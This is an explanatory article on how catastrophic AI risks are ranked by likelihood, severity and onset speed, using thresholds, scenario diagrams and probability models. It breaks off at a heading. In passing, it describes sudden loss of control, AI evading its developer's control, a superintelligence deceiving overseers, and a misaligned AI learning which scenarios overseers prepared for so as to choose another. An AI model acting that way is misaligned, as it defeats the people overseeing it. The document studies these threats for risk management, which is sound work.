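# Prioritising catastrophic AI risks by likelihood, severity and speed of onset

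## What is being ranked and what the three measures mean

Prioritising catastrophic AI risks means deciding which of the very large harms that advanced AI might cause deserve attention first. The systems at issue are mostly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. The harms range from an engineered epidemic to the slow loss of political freedom. No company or government has the staff or money to work on all of them equally, so people who manage these risks rank them, usually by how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, and sometimes by how fast it would arrive once triggered.

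Developers use a ranking to decide what to test a new model for, which safeguards to build and whether to release the model. Legislators and regulators decide which risks developers must assess and report. Governments also divide their own budgets, for instance between hospital readiness and the security of the electricity supply. Insurers have a smaller part so far. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) lists mandatory insurance among the policies that could make developers bear costs that now fall on others, and an insurer selling such cover would need its own ranking to set a price. Ordinary businesses rank risks for much the same practical purpose. *Risk Assessment in Practice* (Curtis and Carey, 2012), a guide written for a group of American accounting and auditing associations, describes a process that directs managers to the most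 important threats and then compares each one with a level of risk the company has already decided to tolerate.

A few families of risk recur on most lists. The most familiar is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to develop weapons or mount cyberattacks. In a sudden loss of control, an AI system would quickly become far more capable than its makers and do things they could not stop. In a gradual loss of control, which could happen without such a capable system, people would hand over work and decisions bit by bit until they depended on AI too heavily to take them back. Concentration of power is the danger that the few companies or governments with the strongest systems gain a lasting hold over everyone else. These families overlap. For example, Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in two of their categories.

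An attack on a power grid is a useful test case. Suppose that in two years, an AI model will be good enough at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems that a small criminal group could use it to black out a whole region. Suppose also that the blackout would begin within hours of the group launching its attack. Both figures are invented, but the gap between them matters for almost every definition that follows.

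### Risk, hazard, event and consequence

Risk managers use two quite different standard definitions of risk. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are those of the organisation applying the standard. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, which is for people who draft safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Harm here means injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment.

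Under the first definition, an AI developer whose objective is market share could list a delayed product launch as a risk alongside a regional blackout. This is one reason why Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, take the stages of their process from ISO 31000 but give priority to Guide 51 on content. They argue that the main objective for frontier AI is to protect human life and physical integrity. However, under Guide 51's definition, a group that used AI to take permanent control of a country without injuring anyone or breaking anything would have caused no harm. A ranking that includes concentration of power therefore has to count damage to institutions as a harm, as Saeri and colleagues did when they asked experts about democratic norms and privacy as well as deaths and money.

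The remaining terms divide a risk into its parts. A hazard is a potential source of harm, an event is an occurrence or a change in circumstances, and a consequence is what the event leads to. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies these terms to cyberattacks. The hazard is a model with offensive cyber capabilities, the event is an attack, and the consequences include damage to critical infrastructure and disrupted supply chains. In the grid case, the model is the hazard, the group's attack is the event, and the blackout is the first consequence. ISO notes that consequences can escalate, as they would if the blackout lasted long enough for hospitals and water supplies to begin failing.

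The distinction matters because people often treat a dangerous capability as though it were already a measured risk. The same model could also help the grid's operators find and repair its weaknesses. Nobody can estimate a probability or a death toll until someone specifies an event and a consequence.

The scheme fits slow risks less well. Chin names the displacement of human labour by AI as the event for gradual loss of control, but that displacement would take years and have no obvious date. Chin accepts that no single event triggers environmental damage from energy-hungry data centres.

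### Likelihood, severity and speed of onset

Likelihood is the probability that a stated harm occurs within a stated period. ISO uses the word more loosely, for any chance of something happening, whether expressed in words or numbers. Curtis and Carey advise stating the period alongside any numerical likelihood, because the number depends on the period. A 2% chance of a blackout each year amounts to nearly 10% over five years.

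The probability of an attack also differs from the probability of harm. In Guide 51, the probability of harm depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether the hazardous event happens, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the damage. If the grid's operators stop half of all attacks, a 4% chance of an attack means a 2% chance of a blackout.

Severity is the size of the harm if it occurs, in deaths, money or lasting damage to institutions. Business texts call it impact, but their version needs some adjustment to suit catastrophes. Curtis and Carey define impact as the effect on the enterprise. Their sample scale includes injuries to outsiders, alongside lost market share, bad press and the departure of senior managers. An AI developer that used the scale unchanged could give the grid attack the top rating because of the lawsuits. A ranking of catastrophic risks has to measure the harm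 to everyone, and most of the people who lost power would have no connection with the developer.

Speed of onset is the time from the triggering event to the harm. Curtis and Carey, who also call it velocity, add it to likelihood and impact because those two measures leave out how quickly a company could respond. Two risks might be equally likely and equally severe, while one unfolds over an afternoon and the other over ten years. Nearly all the useful work against the faster one has to happen beforehand. Curtis and Carey measure to the point when the company first feels the effects. For the grid, that would be within hours, although most of the deaths might come days later as backup generators ran out of fuel. An assessor therefore has to specify which harm the onset time refers to.

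Speed partly overlaps with likelihood. Guide 51 includes the possibility of avoiding harm in the probability, and a fast attack leaves less time to avoid harm. Someone who rates a blackout as more likely because operators could not react in time, and then adds points for speed, counts the same fact twice.

Vulnerability describes how exposed and unprepared the potential victims are. Saeri and colleagues stress exposure and sensitivity, meaning how much someone depends on AI systems and how badly a failure would hurt them, while Curtis and Carey put more weight on preparedness, such as rehearsed plans and financial reserves. A region whose engineers have practised restarting the grid by hand is less vulnerable than one whose engineers have not. An attack on the grid would do less damage there, and stronger controls may also make it less likely to succeed, so vulnerability is better understood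 as a reason for the other scores than as an independent fourth measure.

Any of these scores can describe the world before or after safeguards. Inherent risk is the risk before anyone has acted to reduce it, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. Curtis and Carey found that companies use these terms in two incompatible ways. Some use inherent risk for the risk if today's safeguards fail, and residual risk for the risk if they work. Others use inherent risk for the risk with today's safeguards working, and residual risk for what would remain after further measures now under discussion. With its existing defences working, the grid's risk would therefore be residual under the first usage and inherent under the second.

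Saeri and colleagues describe two scenarios instead of using those words. In "business as usual", organisations continue their existing practices and add no new AI-specific measures. In "pragmatic mitigations", they also make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The figures for the first scenario already reflect any protection from existing practices, so they do not measure the danger of AI without safeguards. Even a careful estimate of residual risk may be too low because, according to the ISO vocabulary in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), residual risk can include risks that nobody has identified.

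### How large a harm counts as catastrophic

"Catastrophic" has no agreed threshold. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. They told their 272 participants that a catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation.

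SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, sets a far lower threshold. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by a California State Assembly committee, set the figure at more than 100 people. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments, in which participants compete to make accurate predictions, with a much higher threshold of 800 million deaths, about a tenth of humanity.

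| Definition | Deaths | Money | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | One incident, of a kind that the law lists |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion in financial loss | Or civilisation-scale intangible harm; between 2025 and 2030 |
| Chin | Several million, as an example | No figure | Or severe disruption of the global social and political order |
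| Forecasting tournaments | 800 million | No figure | About 10% of humanity |

The Delphi study's threshold for deaths is 20,000 times California's, but its threshold for financial loss is only 100 times as high. A blackout that killed 60 people would pass the Californian test on size but would rate as "substantial" on the Delphi scale for physical harm, two levels below "catastrophic". If it also cost $150 billion, it would count as catastrophic in the Delphi study on financial loss alone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent across kinds of harm. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

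The Californian definition limits the cause of the harm as well as its size. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that evades the control of its developer or user, or that carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes with no meaningful human oversight. If the criminal group in the grid example directed the model closely at every step, the attack would seem to fall outside the cyberattack provision, however many people died. Gradual loss of control would also be hard to include, since the harm has to arise from a single incident. The legislature was deciding which risks should trigger legal duties for developers, and a low threshold with a short list of causes suits that purpose much better than it suits a comparison of threats to humanity.

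These choices also affect the probability people assign to a catastrophe. The Delphi panel gave each of its 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe within about five years, while the tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues attribute the lower figures partly to the tournaments' stricter definition. The two groups may also disagree about the danger, but nobody can tell by how much without asking both the same question.

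### Arrival time, speed of onset and takeoff speed

People who call an AI risk "fast" can mean any of three things. Arrival time is how long it will be until the risk becomes possible, which is two years for the grid attack. Speed of onset is the time from the start of the attack to the blackout, which is a few hours. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond it. It describes the progress of AI as a whole, and the grid attack is only one possible result of that progress.

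Arrival time mainly affects likelihood. If the chance of a blackout is 2% a year but the attack is impossible for the first two years, the chance over a five-year period falls from nearly 10% to about 6%. The delay doesn't change how fast the blackout would happen once the attack began. An official who classes the threat as slow because it is two years away has confused the time left to prepare with the time left to react, and may put off preparing until the attack begins and only hours remain.

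Takeoff speed can change the arrival time without changing the speed of onset. If AI systems began to speed up AI research sharply, the model in the example might appear in six months, but the lights would still take hours to go out. Takeoff speed and speed of onset are easiest to confuse in sudden loss of control, because that scenario includes a fast takeoff. Chin describes an AI that rapidly reaches superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of humans, and leaves little time for meaningful preparation. Even then the two are separate, since a takeoff might last months and the harmful acts that followed it only days.

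A gradual risk can also have a very fast onset. Chin's example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share indices fell and recovered in less than half an hour, with almost $1 trillion in market value lost during the fall. Investigators traced the fall to one very large sell order and the automated selling that followed, though trading had shifted to algorithms over a period of years. The onset took minutes, measured from the sell order that triggered the crash. Counting from the first trading algorithms would make this a slow risk, but those years were the period in which the market became vulnerable.

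## Writing each risk as a scenario that can be scored

"Cyber risk" is too broad a category to have a single likelihood or severity. It covers both a stolen password, which is almost certain to happen this year and will hurt hardly anyone, and a regional blackout, which is unlikely but could kill hundreds. If one assessor scores the category four out of five and another scores it two, they may only be picturing different attacks. They can compare scores only after agreeing on a source, an event, a consequence and a period.

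At least one AI developer had a method for scoring likelihood and severity in each risk domain, but no step-by-step account of how the harm would come about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the plans that companies publish for managing dangerous capabilities, gave that developer's plan 14% for risk modelling. Research has a similar gap. Most work on catastrophic AI risk is qualitative and hard to use for setting priorities, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop.

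*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists what a scenario should contain: the initiating hazard or threat, the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events in causal order, the points where safeguards might work or fail, and the final harm. The list doesn't include a time period, so assessors have to add one.

### Listing the candidates

Most assessors start from a taxonomy, a structured list of known risks. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews ten assessment techniques used in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and taxonomies are among the three it recommends most strongly. Ideally the categories cover every risk without overlapping. Koessler and Schuett think full coverage is rarely possible, so they advise companies to keep at least two complementary lists of catastrophic risks and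 review them regularly, for example every three or six months.

A second list helps because it divides the risks differently. One general typology of global catastrophes sorts them by which critical system fails, how the failure spreads and why nobody prevents it. AI appears in the typology only as a weapon. Koessler and Schuett combined its categories in a new way and arrived at a quite different AI scenario, in which food supplies collapse because people have come to rely completely on automated systems and trust them too much.

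Researchers disagree about how complete such a list can be. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) aims to map every possible risk scenario for a model. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) calls listing every harm intractable because there are too many pathways, and recommends borrowing from existing collections of risks, such as the AI Risk Repository. The second position seems more realistic, since anyone can produce another scenario by changing the attacker or the target.

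Assessors can then fill in the list by reasoning forwards or backwards. In scenario analysis, they pick a few driving forces and combine them. For the power grid, these might be whether criminals can freely download the strongest models and whether operators replace their old control systems, which gives four possible futures. In the fishbone method, they start from the blackout and keep asking how it might occur. Koessler and Schuett warn that there is little evidence that scenarios built from driving forces come true, so a scenario's inclusion on the list does not indicate how likely it is.

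### From hazard to harm

The next step is to map how each candidate risk would lead to harm. Chin does this for six risks: cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage, geopolitical conflict, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

Chin first describes each risk along seven dimensions. Intent separates deliberate harm from accidents. Competency is whether the harm comes from a model succeeding at something dangerous or failing at something useful. Entity is who acts, whether people, AI systems or both. Polarity is whether a single agent causes the harm or several do by interacting. Linearity separates risks that unfold step by step from those that involve feedback loops or cascading failures. Reach is whether the harm affects only those involved in the activity or outsiders too. Order separates direct effects from knock-on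 effects, such as political unrest after mass unemployment.

| Risk, as classified by Chin | Intent | Competency | Entity | Polarity | Linearity | Reach | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Intentional | Competent | Humans | Single agent | Linear | Internalised | First |
| Cyberattacks | Intentional | Competent | Variable | Single agent | Linear | Internalised | First |
| Sudden loss of control | Variable | Competent | AI | Single agent | Linear | Internalised | First |
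| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Competent or variable | Variable | Multi-agent | Non-linear | Internalised | First or variable |
| Environmental damage | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Linear | Externalised | First |
| Geopolitical conflict | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Non-linear | Externalised | Second |

The double entries for gradual loss of control reflect a discrepancy between Chin's text and summary table. The dimensions are mainly useful for choosing safeguards. For example, checks on customers suit intentional misuse, while monitoring how AI systems interact suits multi-agent risks. The dimensions are a poor guide to severity. Chin classes the reach of a sudden takeover as internalised, although in Chin's example it ends in human extinction and nearly all the victims would have had no part in building the AI.

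Speed of onset is not one of the seven dimensions either, although Chin mentions that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists "high velocity" as a consideration when selecting risks. The scheme reflects speed only in its split between sudden and gradual loss of control, so anyone ranking risks with it must record the onset time separately.

Chin's pathways show where people could intervene. In gradual loss of control, capable AI spreads through the economy and displaces workers until many cannot afford basic necessities and lose their autonomy. Few people would want to stop useful AI from being built, so most safeguards come after development, in managing its spread and supporting displaced workers. For sudden loss of control, nearly all the safeguards come earlier, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated AI research.

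Some of these pathways are much closer to being scorable than others. For geopolitical conflict, Chin writes that any event could be the trigger. Nobody can assign a probability to that until someone chooses a specific event, such as a naval blockade. The sudden takeover scenario comes from a work of fiction. Chin also pairs each risk with a historical precedent, such as the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, and the Stuxnet computer worm, which reportedly wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. These cases show that such attacks can happen but offer little evidence that they could lead to catastrophe. Chin assigns no probabilities or severities and acknowledges that each pathway is only one of many.

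It can also be unclear where a pathway should begin. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their systems are safe, gives the example of an AI system with a badly specified goal. Such a goal could count as a hazard in any system, or only in a superintelligent one that is deliberately deceiving its overseers. An assessor using the broader reading would have far more scenarios to rank.

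### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram adds safeguards to the pathway. The assessor writes the event in the middle, with lines linking it to its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, then marks on each line the safeguards that could interrupt it. Safeguards on the left prevent the event, while those on the right limit the damage.

For the grid, the event might be criminals taking over the control system. One cause is their access to a capable model, and the developer's checks on customers go on the line between that cause and the event. Another cause is a known weakness that nobody has repaired, which regular updates would address. On the right of the diagram, a rehearsed manual restart could shorten the blackout, and stocks of generator fuel could keep hospitals running. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) includes a guide for interviewing developers of AI agents with the same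 diagram. For each cause, the interviewer asks which controls the developer has applied and what difficulties and trade-offs they involved.

Whether a safeguard belongs on the left or the right depends on the event in the middle. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) takes an AI model giving out dangerous information about weapons as its example of a central event, and places output filtering on the right, among the reactive measures. If the central event were an attack with such a weapon, the same filter would belong on the left. Two teams that choose different central events could therefore report very different amounts of prevention for the same model, so they should agree on the event first.

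The diagram's main weakness is its simplicity. Koessler and Schuett point out that it assumes a straight chain of causes and leaves out interactions, which makes it unsuitable for problems like competition between AI developers. It would miss interactions even in the grid attack, where a blackout could disable the phone network that engineers need for the restart, weakening one of the safeguards against the blackout's consequences. System-theoretic process analysis, which examines how the controls in a whole system affect one another, can handle such cases but takes much longer. Koessler and Schuett suggest starting with a bow tie and saving the longer method for complex issues.

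For gradual harms, the middle of the diagram may stay empty, because permanent disempowerment need not involve a discrete catastrophe, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes. An assessor could choose a milestone, such as a government becoming unable to run its courts without AI, but the choice would be somewhat arbitrary and the score would depend on it.

### Stating the scenario in one sentence

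Once the diagram is finished, the assessor can condense one route through it into a sentence. For the grid, this might be "Between 2027 and 2031, with today's defences in place, a criminal group uses an AI model to attack a regional power grid and causes a blackout that kills at least 100 people." A good test is whether two people who knew the facts in 2032 would agree on whether the event had happened. They probably would for this sentence, but they could easily disagree about whether there had been "serious disruption to infrastructure".

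A scenario can be too detailed to score for likelihood. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes one from the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary bombing in Atlanta that spreads radioactive material. It specifies the street corner, the hour and the wind direction, which insurers need to work out which buildings and workers would be affected. But the probability of that exact bombing at that hour is practically zero, so the likelihood used in a ranking should cover the whole class of similar attacks. The detailed version can still help with estimating severity, though the assessor has to check that it is typical of its class.

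### Harms nobody has listed

Taxonomies and diagrams only help with risks that someone has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophic events into those already observed, those imagined but not yet observed, and those nobody has imagined. They consider the last group the central difficulty in frontier AI, because people can't assign a probability to an event they haven't thought of. They also warn against what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the assumption that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far.

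One proposal is a repeating procedure for moving events from the unimagined group to the imagined one. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or part of government, writes a detailed story of one catastrophe. Insurance underwriters then estimate its probability over a given period and the losses if it happened. They also update their estimates for events that have actually occurred. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story, and starts again with a new one. A useful story includes a point where someone could have averted the disaster, so it can also suggest safeguards.

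The writers and underwriters work separately because a vivid story can make a disaster seem more likely than it is. Underwriters who did not write the story are freer to give it a very low probability. The terrorism programme is only a partial precedent because the Atlanta exercise mainly covered losses and left out probability, which is harder to estimate.

The proposal is based on a model from insurance mathematics. In this model, total risk follows a steady trend with small random movements and sudden jumps, which represent catastrophes. The expected yearly loss from the jumps is their average rate multiplied by their average size. Suppose that a familiar kind of disaster happens once every ten years and costs $10 billion, and an imagined kind would happen once every fifty years and cost $200 billion. Their expected losses are $1 billion and $4 billion a year. An analyst who relies on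 history alone would report $1 billion instead of $5 billion. One who also thought of a quarter of the imagined risk would report $2 billion, which is still $3 billion too low.

However, that shortfall is measured against the underwriters' estimate, and nobody knows the true figure. The model allows for random errors in their estimates but assumes that these cancel out on average. Carpenter and colleagues also consider the case where underwriters are too anxious, and a single exaggerated estimate could push a regulator into banning a technology without good reason. Their more hopeful case assumes, without evidence, that underwriters make smaller errors about larger calamities.

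Several other assumptions limit what the model can rank. It excludes the slow trend by design, so it largely leaves out gradual loss of control. It treats catastrophes as memoryless, meaning that one attack does not change the chance of another. Carpenter and colleagues concede that real attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new weakness, and that damage to a power grid can spread to financial markets. The model also assumes that each round of storytelling is independent and that nobody forgets an imagined event.

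A misaligned AI system might also learn which scenarios its overseers had prepared for and choose a different one. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some stories private, although this would make it harder for organisations to share what they know. They have not tried the procedure on AI risks and say the best way to test whether it is useful is to run it.

### How splitting and merging change the ranking

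Even with well-written scenarios, the way an assessor groups them can change the result. Suppose a ranking by likelihood has three entries: cyberattacks on infrastructure at 6%, an engineered epidemic at 4% and a seizure of power at 3%. Cyberattacks come first. Someone then divides them by target into attacks on power grids, water supplies and banks, at 2% each. The epidemic moves to the top, and the three kinds of cyberattack tie for third place. The danger hasn't changed at all. (If the three kinds are independent, the chance of at least one is about 5.9%, because two could happen in the same period.)

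This gives people a reason to argue over categories. An official seeking money for cyber defence would benefit from listing the danger as one large entry, while a company wanting to play it down could split it into several small ones. Merging can also hide severity, because if most attacks in a combined category would cause bank outages, the average score could conceal the one that would cut off a region's water. Guidance from the consultancy wibas warns managers not to lose important lower-level risks when combining them.

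People who ranked environmental and health risks met this problem long before anyone ranked AI risks. In *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking*, Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000) argue that defining categories involves value choices that can have important effects on the ranking. Konisky reports that differences in the design of comparative risk projects profoundly affected their results. In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) found that the categories in most earlier rankings varied widely and that nobody had assessed whether the results were reproducible. Two groups that agree about every AI scenario may therefore produce different rankings if they use different categories.

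Overlapping categories cause a different error. Suppose the 6% for cyberattacks and the 3% for seizures of power both include the same 1% chance that a political faction attacks infrastructure to take over a country. Adding the two figures gives 9%, but the chance that at least one happens is 8%, assuming no other overlap. Counting the shared scenario only as a cyberattack would lower the figure for seizures of power to 2%. The overlap still matters when choosing safeguards, because a measure that stopped the faction would reduce both risks.

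A few rules make the level of detail fairer. Assessors should fix the categories before anyone sees a score. Morgan and colleagues recommend that most organisations begin with initiating events or, for pollution, with what enters the environment. Sorting by initiating event puts each scenario in one category, so the faction's attack would go under cyberattacks, with a cross-reference under seizures of power. Assessors should split a category only if its parts need different safeguards or differ greatly in severity or speed of onset, and they should apply the same test to every category. If they separate attacks on grids from attacks on banks for this reason, they should also consider separating deliberate epidemics from accidental ones.

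All entries should use the same period, minimum harm and assumption about safeguards. An assessor who splits a category should publish the total beside the parts, so that readers see, for example, a total of 6% as well as three entries of 2%.

Ranking the risks again under a second set of categories also helps, because it would show which risks stay near the top under both. Morgan and colleagues doubt that agencies would have the resources or patience to repeat a whole exercise, though they suggest that other groups might. Regrouping scenarios that already have scores takes much less work.

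## Estimating likelihood

Nuclear engineers and aircraft designers have to estimate the chance of accidents that have seldom or never happened. They count small failures and calculate how often these would combine to cause such an accident. Researchers have begun adapting this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, to AI.

### Fault trees and event trees

Ziosi and colleagues describe how risk modellers in the nuclear industry combine two diagrams. A fault tree starts with the accident and works down to its root causes. If two things must both go wrong, the modellers multiply their probabilities. If either is enough, they add the probabilities and subtract the chance of both. An event tree works forward from an initiating event, such as a power cut, and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail.

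Suppose a reactor loses outside power once every 20 years on average. Each of its two backup generators fails to start 1% of the time, and operators fail to restore cooling by other means one time in ten. If the generators fail independently, the chance of core damage is 1/20 × 1/10,000 × 1/10, or one in 2 million a year. Now suppose one power cut in 1,000 comes with a flood that disables both generators. The chance of core damage rises elevenfold, to about one in 180,000 a year. Nearly all of the risk now comes from the flood, so adding a third generator in the same basement would reduce it very little.

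Regulators compare such results with numerical targets. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 a year for core damage at a reactor. A country whose 50 reactors each only just met it could expect one such accident every 200 years. In aviation, the probability of catastrophic failure must be below one in a billion per flight hour under the strictest requirements, according to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. At exactly that rate, 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would have one such failure about every 330 years on average.

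### What replaces failure data for AI

These calculations work because generators and valves of the same type run for years in many plants, so operators can count how often they fail, and because engineers know how the parts connect. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* argues that modern AI has neither advantage. A neural network does not divide neatly into parts with known failure rates. Developers keep changing it through further training and new releases, and a capable system may fail in ways its designers never considered. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Human attackers also adapt and, unlike floods, can seek out unprotected equipment.

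Assessors therefore have to combine other kinds of evidence. Ziosi and colleagues list incident reports, capability tests, data on how people use AI systems, and uplift studies, which measure how much AI improves people's ability to cause harm. All of these leave gaps. Incident reports cover only what has already happened and come to light. Capability tests show the least a model can do, because testers may fail to draw out a dangerous ability that it has. An uplift study usually covers one part of a long pathway to harm.

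Ziosi and colleagues say that how to combine these sources is still an open problem. This is hardest for improbable, very severe harms, where historical data are sparse or absent, and loss of control has no relevant record. Expert judgement can fill the gap, but they point out that researchers have barely explored how to use it for frontier AI and where it fails.

Some risks have much better data than others. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts convened by an Oxford research group, describes cyberattacks as one of the easier risks to estimate. Security specialists have recorded attacks for years, which gives a baseline, and minor AI-enabled attacks on weak systems will probably come before major attacks on well-defended ones. An engineered epidemic or a sudden loss of control may come without a similar series of small warnings. A 2% estimate for a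 cyberattack may therefore rest on much more evidence than a 2% estimate for a loss of control.

### Probabilistic risk assessment adapted to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* sets out a procedure that does not require failure rates. The accompanying spreadsheet was an early version in its first user tests when the paper appeared.

Assessors first decide how thorough to be and what period the likelihoods will cover. They then go through a list of the system's features in four groups: its capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its access and tools, and the parts of society it could affect. They imagine each feature at the highest level plausible for that system, hold everything else constant, and ask what new harm would become possible. For the power grid, they might suppose that somebody connects the model to an operator's control software while its hacking skill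 stays the same.

Next, assessors describe a pathway from the feature to a harm, reasoning forwards as in an event tree and backwards as in a fault tree. They consider the system's successes as well as its mistakes, and check whether two features together would be more dangerous than either alone.

After rating an outcome's severity, assessors estimate its likelihood by dividing the pathway to it into steps. The simplest version has three: the probability that the capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability of harm if someone does. With invented values of 80%, 10% and 5%, the result is 0.4%. The second and third figures have to assume that the previous step has happened. Lowering the 10% because the capability might not exist would count that doubt twice, since the 80% already accounts for it.

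Assessors then place the result in one of nine likelihood bands. The highest covers odds of 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything less likely than one in a trillion. They can choose a lower band if there is good evidence that the system lacks something the pathway requires. They also record their evidence and assumptions, and how much the estimate would change if an important assumption were wrong.

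When a team estimates likelihood, each member first makes their own estimate. If the estimates differ widely, the members compare their reasons and revise, and the final score uses the highest revised estimate. Using the highest is a sensible precaution in a safety review, where underestimating a danger is worse than overestimating it. In a ranking, however, it would push up the risks that assessors disagree about most, which are not necessarily the most likely.

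### A quantitative model of AI-enabled cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate the expected annual loss, in dollars, from each of nine scenarios. The project was led from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state agencies. The estimate for each scenario is the product of four numbers: how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.

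To estimate each attack's chance of success, the team split it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the team multiplied together the probability of each step, given that the previous one had succeeded. Small improvements at each step can therefore greatly increase the overall chance. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of success, the attack has about a 33% chance. If AI raised each step to 90%, the overall chance would be 59%.

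The team first estimated the inputs for attackers who got no real benefit from AI, mostly using data from the previous two or three years. Estimators then judged how each input would change if attackers had unrestricted use of an AI model that could solve a given task on one of two cybersecurity benchmarks. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly drew a random value for each input from one estimator's plausible range and multiplied the values. This produced a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

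With the best AI available in October 2025, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most for amateur phishing. No single input explained all seven increases. The expected loss fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues give two reasons: the estimators thought that current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, and they gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average by excluding some very high values. The narrower ranges are a flaw in the method, so the two decreases are weak evidence that AI makes anyone safer.

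AI has advanced considerably since then. The team also modelled an AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks they chose, and the expected losses were higher still. Both sets of results assume that attackers can get around developers' safeguards and that defenders do not improve, so the loss estimates are probably too high. However, the scenarios leave out entirely new kinds of attack.

The main problem with using the model to rank catastrophes is that it produces an expected loss. A figure of $1 billion a year could mean a thousand attacks costing $1 million each, or a 1% chance of one costing $100 billion. Murray and colleagues accept that their method deals poorly with such extreme cases, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability of losses above a certain amount. Ranking catastrophes requires that probability. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures,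 but think the results can help people set priorities.

### How much AI adds to a risk

AI's effect on the likelihood of a successful attack is easier to see with fewer inputs. Suppose serious groups make 10 attempts a year at some catastrophic attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success without AI and 0.4% with it. The chance of at least one success is one minus the chance that all ten fail. Without AI, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1.0% a year. With AI, it is 1 − 0.996¹⁰, or about 3.9%. AI therefore adds about 2.9 percentage points.

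For a real attack, any of the three inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The table shows how many percentage points AI would add if only one input changed.

| Input | Central value | Points added if the input is a third as large | Points added if it is three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Success without AI | 0.1% | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Success with AI | 0.4% | 0.3 | 10.4 |

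If all three inputs are wrong at once, the range is far wider, from AI reducing the risk by about 4.7 points to AI increasing it by about 29 points. The risk falls at the low end because attackers there are less than half as likely to succeed with AI as without it.

The middle row shows why it matters whether a figure describes the whole risk or only AI's contribution. If attackers are already three times as likely to succeed without AI, AI adds only 1.0 percentage point, but the total is still 3.9%. A health ministry deciding how much to prepare needs the total, while a developer deciding whether to release a model is more interested in AI's contribution.

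The example also assumes that AI doesn't change the number of attempts. If easier attacks attracted more people and the number rose from 10 to 30, the yearly chance would reach 11.3%, and AI would be adding 10.3 percentage points. Murray and colleagues measure the increase in the chance of success ("efficacy uplift") separately from the increase in the number of attacks ("volume uplift"). The example further assumes that the attempts are independent, which may not hold if all ten groups rely on the same model and get the same bad advice.

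### Evidence from a biology trial

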